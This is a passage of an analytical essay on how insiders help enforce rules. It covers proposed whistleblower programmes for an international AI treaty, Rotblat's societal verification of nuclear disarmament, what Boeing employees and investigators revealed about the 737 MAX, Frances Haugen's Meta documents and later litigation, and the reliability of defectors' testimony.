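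They propose six largely independent layers of checking. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The technical layers still need much research, but states could start a whistleblower programme with little preparation.

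Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. The published credits name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, without counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and accountants may also notice an undeclared data centre. Whistleblowers would strengthen the technical layers of enforcement too, because a state would need engineers to tamper with the chips or sensors, and any of those engineers might report the tampering.

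The main difficulty is reaching staff whose own government watches them. Encryption protects a message in transit, but it does little for someone whose computer is compromised or whose desk is on camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the treaty require each state to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informer.

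A state could leave people off the list or send impostors. To detect this, inspectors could compare the list with public records and check whether the visitors know what their jobs would require. The visitors could also reveal the deception. During a visit, employees could check their employer's declarations about their work. Someone who has never heard of a violation may still notice that the employer declared far less computing than a project actually used.

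To prevent the visits from becoming a way to steal technology, Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree in advance on what staff may disclose. Staff could describe a suspected violation in enough detail for it to be investigated, but could not hand over models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. The two sides would also agree on what inspectors may ask, so employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. To discourage invented accusations, the programme could withhold payment until a report is independently confirmed.

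Developers could try a milder version without a treaty. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety policy, partly by interviewing staff. Employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but they may still censor themselves in routine interviews.

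### Rotblat and societal verification

The idea of using a state's own citizens to check a treaty goes back to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report from Princeton. Others developed it in the 1950s, including Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drafted a United Nations rule that would oblige anyone who knew of a violation to report it. Informants would receive rewards, and they and their families would be offered asylum. In 1961 Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false.

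The name "societal verification" comes from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later campaigned against it. Rotblat (1993) argued in *Societal Verification* that inspections and satellites were good enough for treaties that reduced nuclear arsenals but not for a ban, because a state that hid even a few weapons could blackmail a disarmed world. He wanted the ban treaty to make reporting violations "the right and the civic duty of the citizen", and to require every member to write this into national law.

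Rotblat differed from Beri and Baker on two points. He thought people should report out of moral obligation, and that payment might encourage false reports. He would also have ignored anonymous reports and investigated the good faith of anyone who made a report, because a state planning to cheat might flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. His rule would deter liars, but also honest people who feared for their families. Visits like those Baker and colleagues describe would reduce this problem, since inspectors would know who was speaking and the employer would not.

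Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six countries as evidence that people would report on their own governments. In each country, at least half of those asked said they would report secret nuclear weapons work, and scientists and engineers were more willing (84%) than others (69%). The poll is weak evidence, because all six countries were democracies and nobody risked anything by saying yes. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison for revealing details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986.

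Governments have shown little interest in such a clause. In 2017, states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) recommended that they include a "Rotblat clause", but they did not agree to one. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, so a wish to hide an arsenal doesn't explain the refusal. Rotblat had foreseen that states might see a demand for new national laws as an attack on their sovereignty.

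Outsiders have taken up more of his idea than governments have, but they look for evidence themselves rather than report from the inside. Bansak (2012) imagined citizens helping to monitor a nuclear test ban with earthquake-sensing apps on their phones. Private analysts now study satellite pictures of suspected nuclear sites. Most of them work in Western countries, and they tend to look at countries that already worry the United States and its allies, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*.

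An AI treaty might be easier to accept if it strictly limited what staff could reveal. Baker and colleagues think governments may see a formal programme as more legitimate than spying. But disputes over commercial secrets hampered the inspections of Russian laboratories in the 1990s, and AI companies also have valuable secrets.

### Whether it could work inside a secret state programme

Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq to test whether his proposal could work in a dictatorship. Iraq could join the treaty and accept monitoring offices that its citizens could approach, or stay out and face sanctions as a suspected cheat. He thought a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

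This argument works only if nearly every other state has already joined. Until then, other governments learn little from a refusal, because honest states also refuse. A dictator could also sign the treaty and rely on fear to keep informants quiet. Asylum protects an informant who escapes with the whole family, but not relatives who stay behind.

The Soviet biological weapons programme would have been hard to expose even with inspectors in the country. Many of its scientists believed that their research was defensive, so in an interview they would have repeated the official story in good faith. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan has the same weakness, because a state could confine a violation to a small group of loyal people, keep them under surveillance and tell everyone else nothing.

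Large AI projects are harder to disguise in this way, because the amount of computing can reveal a violation. A maintenance worker may not know what a model is for but can still see that a supposedly idle building is running at full power. This advantage may shrink as AI systems take over engineering work, since fewer people would need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest training these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, although the people who removed it would know about the violation.

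## What crashes and employees each revealed at Boeing

People who want insiders to help with enforcement already have much of what they ask for in aviation. An American law passed in 2000 protects many aviation workers who report safety violations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises some Boeing engineers to check designs on its behalf. Accident investigators also have the power to examine wreckage, flight recorders and company files.

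Boeing is therefore a good test of who finds out first. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and another 737 MAX lost part of its fuselage in flight in January 2024. Employees knew about several of the dangers beforehand, but the public learned of most of them only after people had died.

### What MCAS did

Boeing redesigned the 737 around larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. A sensor on the outside of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

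The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Pilots could stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018 on which a bad sensor set off MCAS. A third pilot, travelling in the flight deck, told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian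 Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed and, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of their manual. Pilots also didn't know that, on most of the aircraft, the alert that should have warned them when the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing had discovered that fault in 2017 but told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash.

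Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the new model without expensive simulator training, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary.

### When each fact came out

| Made public | What people learned | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | MCAS existed, and a false sensor reading had set it off on the Lion Air flight | Accident investigators, and Boeing in messages to airlines |
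| March 2019 | MCAS could move the stabiliser about four times as far as Boeing's first safety analysis stated | Journalists, with help from FAA engineers |
| April 2019 | Workers had found metal shavings near wiring in the 787 | Employees, including John Barnett, through journalists |
| October 2019 | Managers had rejected a system that might have caught false readings | An employee, Curtis Ewbank, through journalists |
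| October 2019 | A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether one bad sensor could trigger MCAS | Congress |
| December 2019 | A factory manager had asked Boeing to stop production in 2018 | An employee, Ed Pierson, through journalists and Congress |
| December 2019 | After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that about 15 more could follow without a fix | Congress, from the regulator's files |
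| January 2020 | Boeing staff had mocked the aircraft and its regulators in private | Boeing, which had given the messages to Congress |
| 8 January 2024 | Bolts might have been missing from the 737 MAX that lost a panel | Accident investigators |
| 16 January 2024 | How Boeing's factory could have left them out | An anonymous employee |
| February 2024 | A photograph showed the panel in place without its bolts | Accident investigators, from Boeing's files |
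| April 2024 | An engineer alleged that Boeing had joined 787 fuselage sections badly | An employee, Sam Salehpour |
| June 2025 | Nobody had recorded opening the panel or inspected it afterwards | Accident investigators |

Accident investigators were the first to find what had brought the Lion Air flight down. They had a flight recorder and would have found MCAS even if every Boeing employee had stayed silent. But insiders came close to making flaws in the safety analysis public before the Ethiopian crash. FAA engineers had told the *Seattle Times* about the flaws, and the newspaper put their criticisms to Boeing and the FAA several days before the crash. It published the story a week after the crash.

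Congress supplied most of the evidence about what Boeing and the FAA had known. The House transportation committee collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. Many whistleblowers also contacted the committee directly, so some discoveries credited to Congress may have begun with an employee who told the staff what to ask for.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about how the report assigns blame, but the emails and test results it quotes are Boeing's own.

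### What employees had said

Ed Pierson gave the most explicit warning before either crash. He was a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, which was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52 while parts arrived late and staff worked heavy overtime. On 9 June 2018 he emailed the programme's general manager to say that all his "internal warning bells" were going off and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked Boeing to stop the line until it caught up. The two met in July, but production continued, and Pierson retired in August.

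After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December 2018 and to its board in February 2019. He went to government agencies after the second crash. He did not speak publicly until December 2019, 18 months after his first email, when he gave interviews and testified to the House committee.

It is doubtful that the problems Pierson described caused the crashes. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight was a used part, rebuilt by a Florida company, that a mechanic had fitted the day before. Pierson replied that the original sensor shouldn't have needed replacing on an aircraft a few months old. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults from the factory for the second crash, but the American safety board thought something had hit the sensor, probably a bird. In either case, MCAS turned one bad reading into a disaster, and Pierson's emails had not mentioned MCAS.

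Curtis Ewbank was an engineer who worked on flight deck systems while Boeing was designing the 737 MAX. He and some colleagues wanted to add synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from other measurements and so helps show when a sensor is wrong. The 787 already had it. Ewbank said managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might have required.

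Ewbank left Boeing in 2015, later returned, and filed a formal internal complaint only after the second crash. Newspapers reported the complaint in October 2019. He acknowledged that nobody could be certain the system would have prevented the accidents. His account is good evidence that Boeing weighed safety features against training costs, but he did not warn anyone before the crashes that MCAS would cause an accident.

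In January 2020 Boeing released messages that other staff had sent each other. In 2017 an employee wrote that the aircraft was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". In 2018 another asked a colleague whether he would let his family fly with a crew trained on a 737 MAX simulator, and said that he himself wouldn't. Much of the correspondence was about faults in the simulators and Boeing's efforts to avoid simulator training. These employees were not whistleblowers, because they were complaining to people who couldn't or wouldn't act.

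In 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave this exchange to federal prosecutors in February 2019, before the second crash, but didn't give it to the FAA until October. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

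### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines want an emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the two seats closest to the hole happened to be empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, sent a team.

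Four bolts normally stop a door plug from sliding upwards off the fittings that hold it in. The plug turned up in a Portland neighbourhood two days after it blew off an Alaska Airlines plane, but nobody found the bolts. By 9 January investigators wanted to know whether anyone had installed them, according to Rush, Koenig and Krisher's (2024) *Boeing loose-door scandal widens as federal investigators probe missing bolts on plane*. According to ABC17 News' *Before part of an Alaska Airlines plane blew off, Boeing had removed*, Boeing's chief executive told staff that day that the company had made a "mistake", but he didn't say what it was.

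A week later, someone using the name "throwawayboeing" posted a long comment under an article on Leeham News, an aviation industry site. The blogger Rayne dates it to 16 January in *Boeing 737 MAX 9*, and a pilots' forum has the full text under the heading *Boeing internal whistleblower RE: MAX DOOR*. The writer claimed to be a current Boeing employee quoting from the company's records, and told readers not to take this on trust. According to Negroni, Leeham's editor noted that nobody had corroborated the details but that the description of Boeing's record systems was accurate.

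The NTSB published its preliminary report on 6 February, which makes it possible to check the comment point by point.

| Anonymous comment | Preliminary report |
|---|---|
| Boeing delivered the aircraft without the four bolts | Agrees: the damage showed that all four were missing before the plug moved |
| On 1 September 2023 a team reported bad rivets at the left door plug | Agrees on the date, and counts five damaged rivets in the frame beside the plug |
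| Staff of Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, painted over the rivets instead of fixing them | Does not cover this |
| Workers had to open the plug to replace a damaged seal | Differs: they had to open it to replace the rivets |
| Boeing closed the job on 19 September | Agrees that Spirit finished the rivets that day; a photograph from the same day shows no bolts in the three positions visible |
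| Nobody created the record that would have triggered an inspection | Leaves this open: investigators were still looking for the paperwork |
| Checks of these doors and plugs had found 392 defects in a year | Does not cover this |

The comment was right about the bolts, the rivets and the dates, which is good evidence that the writer had seen Boeing's records. In June 2025 the NTSB also confirmed the writer's account of the paperwork. *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (NTSB, 2025) says that workers opened the plug on 18 September 2023 without the required documents and closed it the next day. Without the documents, no quality inspection took place.

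The comment also explained how this could happen. Boeing used one system for official build records and another as a message board for chasing delays. According to the comment, staff used the message board to discuss whether the plug had to be removed or only opened. Someone decided that opening it didn't count as removing it, so nobody made a removal record in the official system. But the bolts have to come out either way, and the comment said Boeing should have created the record in both cases.

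The insider added little on whether the bolts were missing, since investigators already suspected it and confirmed it three weeks later. But the comment gave the public an account of why they were missing about 17 months before the NTSB reached its conclusions. Readers could not have known in January 2024 that this account was correct, though a *Seattle Times* story the following week helped by reporting that Boeing's own mechanics had wrongly reinstalled the plug. HeraldNet, which reprinted the story, noted that this would make Boeing, rather than Spirit, primarily at fault.

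Investigators never established who had left the bolts out. In its updates on the accident, Boeing responded that "if the door plug removal was undocumented there would be no documentation to share". Security cameras had recorded over their footage from that month. The factory's door team had 24 people, but only one had experience of removing a plug, according to Good Morning America, and none of the specialists was working when someone closed this one. The person responsible could supply the missing information but, as far as is publicly known, has not.

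### Claims about the 787

Sam Salehpour and John Barnett both made claims about the 787, a larger aircraft. No 787 accident has been traced to the faults they described, so investigators had no wreckage they could use to test these claims.

In January 2024 Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told the FAA that workers were joining sections of the fuselage improperly, and in April he told the *New York Times* the same. Small gaps remain when two sections meet, and workers are supposed to fill any wider than five thousandths of an inch. He said they often forced the gaps closed instead, which could make the structure wear out early. According to OPB's *Another Boeing whistleblower says he faced retaliation for reporting 'shortcuts'* (2024), he said he wanted to prevent crashes and see the company succeed. He also said that Boeing had ignored him for years and moved him to another aircraft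 programme.

Boeing called the claims "inaccurate" and said it had put a 787 structure through 165,000 simulated flights, several times its expected life, without finding fatigue in the airframe. The test is substantial evidence for the design, but it would not settle the matter if the test structure lacked the gaps that Salehpour described.

The FAA already knew about the gaps. Boeing had disclosed problems with them in 2020, and it stopped delivering 787s for most of the next two years while it and the FAA worked out a remedy. Salehpour disputed whether the remedy had dealt with the danger. The FAA investigated his allegations without grounding the aircraft.

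After the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened its own inquiry, more whistleblowers approached it with claims that Boeing was mismanaging defective parts and cutting inspections, according to a subcommittee memorandum (2024).

The outcome of Barnett's claims is clearer. Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until 2017, said that staff took defective parts from scrap bins to avoid delays, that metal shavings lay near wiring, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems failed in a test. In 2017 the FAA found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts and ordered Boeing to correct this. It also required Boeing to clear shavings from the aircraft before delivery. Boeing admitted that some oxygen bottles from a supplier had failed but denied fitting any of them to aircraft.

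The FAA's findings support Barnett on the missing parts, though they don't show that any of them ended up in an aircraft. He also accused Boeing of forcing him out, and was still pursuing that complaint when he died in March 2024, before he had finished giving evidence. The police concluded that he had killed himself. His family sued Boeing a year later and settled in May 2025.

### Why the warnings did not prevent the accidents

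Boeing employees knew about the danger of MCAS long before Lion Air took delivery of its aircraft. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. Colleagues heard both warnings, but Boeing kept MCAS reliant on a single sensor and did not give the FAA the simulator result.

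The engineer who asked about the sensor was one of the Boeing employees authorised to check the company's work for the FAA. This arrangement gave insiders a direct role in enforcement, but Boeing still paid them and managed their careers, and they didn't reliably pass on what they knew. This suggests that giving insiders an official role isn't enough. Beri and Baker's proposed AI office would at least be independent of the employer.

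Even an independent office might have had trouble with MCAS, because it was far from clear that the design broke a rule. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had met the regulations, and the House transportation committee concluded that the regulations were flawed. If the design broke no rule, there would have been no fine, and so no reward for reporting it.

Another problem was that Pierson reported a general danger to the people responsible for the production schedule. Stopping the line would have cost Boeing a great deal, and he could not point to a particular aircraft or part that would fail. A shutdown might have prevented other defects, but every 737 MAX would still have had MCAS.

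The FAA knew about MCAS before the second crash, so concealment inside Boeing was no longer the main obstacle. In December 2018 the agency had estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, assuming that pilots who had received new instructions would cope. An employee who reported MCAS to the FAA that winter would have told it little new. Passengers and pilots did not know about the estimate, so a leak to the press might have made a difference, though it is impossible to say whether airlines would have grounded the aircraft.

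The door plug failed for a more ordinary reason, because apparently nobody noticed that its bolts were missing and so nobody had anything to report. Even the photograph of the plug without its bolts came from a text message in which Boeing staff were discussing how to put the cabin interior back. Boeing and the FAA did know that workers often failed to record the removal of parts. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB blames the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct these "repetitive and systemic" lapses.

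Employees reported far more after the accident made headlines. A Boeing vice president said staff filed as many reports in January and February 2024 as in all of 2023 (Koenig, 2024). Boeing's factories almost certainly did not become several times more dangerous in two months, so employees had probably left many problems unreported, though some of the increase may have come from reports of trivial problems or from Boeing asking for reports more insistently.

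## Frances Haugen and what documents prove

Much of what the public knows about Boeing's decisions comes from emails and test results that Congress obtained from the company. If engineers had described the same events from memory, Boeing could have said they misremembered or held a grudge. A dated email shows what someone knew by a certain day, in words written before anyone was arguing about blame. Lawyers and reporters can also compare it with what the company was telling the public at the time. But people can forge documents, and the author of a genuine one may have been wrong.

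In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied a huge amount of the company's internal research and gave it to reporters and regulators. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, argued about what the documents meant but did not dismiss them as fakes.

### How the documents got out

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on civic integrity, which included political misinformation. Facebook broke up her team after the 2020 American election. The company's researchers posted their work on an internal network that most staff could read, so she could see studies by teams she had never worked with. In the months before she left in May 2021, she photographed these studies on her screen. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* puts the total at tens of thousands of pages.

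The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on the documents on 13 September 2021, without naming her. She also complained to the SEC, accusing Facebook of "material misrepresentations and omissions" in what it told investors, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021). No law obliged Facebook to publish its research on teenagers, but a listed company may not mislead its shareholders, so her complaint alleged a breach the regulator could act on. The SEC has not announced any case based on it.

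Haugen gave her name in a television interview on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later. By late October, Fortune (2021) reported, some of the documents had also gone to five state attorneys general. A group of American news organisations and a group of European ones had copies with the names of users and junior staff blacked out. Haugen was therefore a whistleblower to the SEC and a leaker to the press. Because many newsrooms had the same files, the public did not have to rely on one newspaper's selection.

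### What the research on teenage girls measured

On 14 September the *Journal* reported that Facebook knew its app Instagram was toxic for many teenage girls. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* summarises the evidence. A 2019 internal presentation contained the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Slides from March 2020 gave a narrower finding, that 32% of girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

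If 40 girls in every 100 feel bad about their bodies, 32% of them is about 13 girls, not 33. Facebook said that the 2019 figure also covered only girls who already had body image problems. If so, its own researchers had written a misleading headline. The presentation is good evidence of what staff told each other in 2019 but weaker evidence about teenagers.

The research also recorded what girls believed Instagram did to them. A girl may blame the app for a feeling she would have had anyway, or fail to notice an effect it does have. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these girls with another group, for instance similar girls who had stopped using Instagram.

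Facebook made three objections.

- **Sample size.** It said that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. This was a fair point about the focus groups, but Hindustan Times reports that other studies surveyed tens of thousands of people. One questioned more than 50,000 in ten countries and found that 48% of teenage girls always or often compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram.
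- **Context.** Facebook said that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem more often said Instagram helped than that it hurt. Body image was the exception. This is the strongest objection, because readers of the first story could easily have missed how many girls found the app helpful. It doesn't remove the finding on body image, though, and an app that helps most users can still harm a large number.
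- **Selection.** The *Journal* had reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that this came to about 1% of everyone surveyed. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they give very different impressions.

Facebook then published two of the presentations itself, with notes disputing some of its researchers' headings. That gave outsiders more context and confirmed that the leaked material was genuine.

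The documents' dates damaged Facebook more than the percentages in them did. In May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". By then, Facebook's researchers had been presenting findings of harm for about two years. Mosseri may have believed the effects were small on average, but Facebook could no longer say that nobody had warned it. A former employee could have described a worrying presentation from memory, but would have had trouble proving what was on the slides or when colleagues saw them.

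### Exemptions for prominent users

The *Journal*'s first story was about a programme called cross-check, or XCheck. Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone. The documents showed that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million prominent accounts in 2020. Some users in the programme were exempt from penalties, and others could leave up posts that broke the rules until a reviewer checked them, which often didn't happen. In a confidential 2019 review, staff wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

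Outsiders already knew that popular Facebook pages got special treatment, because a British television reporter had discovered it in 2018 while working undercover for a company that moderated posts for Facebook. Facebook replied that cross-check was only a second look to make sure it had applied its rules correctly. The reporter could not find out how many accounts the programme covered, or know that Facebook's own staff would soon conclude that the company's public description of it was wrong.

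Facebook's objection about sample size did not apply here, because this evidence came from a count of accounts and an internal audit, not a survey. The company accepted that some criticism of cross-check was fair, but said that much of the material was old and that the *Journal* had played down the fact that Facebook's own staff had found the problem and were working on it. That context was reasonable to raise, but in raising it Facebook conceded that the problem was real. Facebook had also told its Oversight Board, a panel it funds to review its decisions about posts, that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. The board said in October 2021 that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and in 2022 it found that the programme seemed designed mainly to serve business interests.

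### Whether she shaped European laws

Haugen could have influenced only the later changes to two large laws on internet platforms that people often credit her with shaping, the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European Commission had proposed the first in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021. She did not testify to a British parliamentary committee until October 2021, or to the European Parliament until that November.

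| Subject | Draft | Final law | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (EU) | The largest platforms must assess risks, including to children's rights | Adds serious harm to physical and mental well-being | Members of the European Parliament had proposed over 2,000 amendments by summer 2021 |
| Advertising to children (EU) | Platforms must label adverts and explain their targeting | Bans adverts targeted by profiling a child | The European Parliament had called for limits on targeted adverts in 2020 |
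| Access to data (EU) | University researchers may apply | Adds non-profit research groups | Researchers had long asked for wider access |
| Managers who withhold information (UK) | Criminal liability might follow after about two years | Brings liability forward and adds offences such as destroying evidence | Children's charities wanted tougher penalties |
| Risk assessments (UK) | No duty to publish | The largest platforms must publish summaries | A 2022 inquest linked a girl's death to social media |

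The mental health wording is the change most likely to have come from her. It closely matches the Instagram research, and the European Parliament adopted a version of it about ten weeks after she testified. The British changes on evidence are also consistent with her influence, since she had shown how much a company could know without telling a regulator. But the central duty in both laws, to assess and reduce risks or face very large fines, was in the drafts before she went public. She probably made the laws easier to pass and somewhat stronger, but there is little evidence that she changed their design.

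In the United States, where she testified first, Congress passed no comparable law in response. The two senators who led her hearing introduced a children's online safety bill in 2022. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year.

### The documents in court

The clearest legal effects came through American state governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that a group of attorneys general began investigating after the *Journal*'s stories, and that 29 states sued Meta in 2023. In August 2026, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the deal sets default time limits for users under 18 and bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Meta denied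 the allegations.

Juries had already begun to rule against the company. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, holding Meta responsible for 70% of it, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta appealed in July, the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. In October it settled with another young plaintiff during a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

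The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate child safety case. A judge added $567 million in August for a fund to reduce the harm to young people. The jurors had to decide whether specific public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other executives had misled users, PBS reports. Internal documents are especially useful for a question like that, because jurors can compare what executives told the public with what their staff wrote.

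Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, reports that jurors in a second New Mexico trial watched a recorded interview in which the state's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about the cross-check list. In September the jurors found 26 of 29 public statements by Meta and its executives wilfully deceptive. The statements concerned the misuse of users' data as well as hate speech, violence and misinformation, so the verdict doesn't show how much the cross-check evidence mattered. Meta rejects the verdict, and a judge has yet to set the penalty.

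Haugen supplied only part of the evidence in these cases. Hindustan Times describes the Los Angeles evidence as a mix of whistleblowers' documents and files that lawyers had forced the companies to produce, including a memo about recruiting "tweens", children just short of their teens. In the first New Mexico case, state agents also posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The agents worked from outside Meta, and their method would have worked without Haugen.

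Some of these lawsuits would probably have happened anyway. In May 2021, before the leak, 44 attorneys general had asked Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Attorneys general can demand a company's files before they sue, but this is easier when they know what to ask for. The states learned from Haugen's documents that the research existed and roughly what was in it. Without her, much of this evidence might have come out years later, or stayed in Meta's files if the states had never asked for it.

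The documents could not settle whether Instagram had caused the harm. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico court acknowledged many other causes, including poverty and violence. It found that social media was also a cause, relying on expert witnesses and official health warnings for that finding.

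### What Meta's researchers wrote down afterwards

Soon after the leak, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussion groups where staff shared safety work. Four years later, on 9 September 2025, two former researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the restrictions had gone much further.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025), who studied children's safety in Meta's virtual reality headsets, recalled that managers said the new rules would protect researchers by keeping them out of future "leaks". A company lawyer reviewed her work and told her what she could study, and she doubted that she could have published her early 2022 reports just a year later. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) said that lawyers approved research plans and reports, and that reviewers softened or deleted findings. He said Meta also had recordings and notes destroyed, so the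 only remaining record of some problems was the researchers' memories.

In one of his studies, 44% of headset users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance that researchers should not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image, which was the subject of the most damaging of Haugen's documents.

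Meta rejected these accounts as a few examples chosen to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law can require a company to delete data collected about young children without a parent's consent. That might explain some deletions, but not why researchers couldn't ask teenagers about body image.

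Involving lawyers may also keep research from the courts. American law generally protects confidential legal advice, so a company can try to withhold a report by arguing that its lawyers were advising on it. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that this protection did not cover some of Meta's messages, because its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings that might increase the company's liability. The judge in the states' case also raised concerns about how Meta was using the protection, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

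Meta kept putting things in writing after the leak. The New Mexico court relied on an internal presentation from August 2022, nearly a year later, which found that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use in a given week. The court also cited research from June 2023. The people behind the 2025 disclosure had documents too, including some of the instructions on what not to ask.

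The leak therefore seems to have led Meta to keep fewer records on some subjects, particularly children in virtual reality, but not to stop keeping them. It also made the records harder for one person to collect. Haugen could read research from across the company, whereas the six current and former researchers who contributed to the 2025 disclosure described their own work. Savage told the senators she wished she could say what percentage of children came to harm in virtual reality. She had seen it happen and heard about it from parents, but she had no figure because Meta had not let her do the research.

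## Medvedev, Alibek, Curveball and what testimony alone proves

Savage could give the senators little more than her word about how often children came to harm. Many defectors and émigrés have the same problem, because people who leave a police state rarely bring files. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described a nuclear accident, and senior Western experts wrongly dismissed him. Ken Alibek, the second senior defector from Biopreparat, was reliable about work he had managed but much less reliable about other countries. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball invented mobile germ-weapons plants, and the American government used his story to argue for war.

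### Medvedev and the Kyshtym accident

In November 1976 the British magazine *New Scientist* published *Two decades of dissidence*, Medvedev's (1976) article about dissent among Soviet scientists. In it he mentioned that buried nuclear waste in the Urals had exploded in 1958, that strong winds had blown radioactive clouds hundreds of miles, and that hundreds of people had died. According to Patterson (1979), who reviewed Medvedev's later book on the accident, Medvedev had no idea that this would be news to Western experts. Within days Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "pure science fiction" and "a figment of the imagination".

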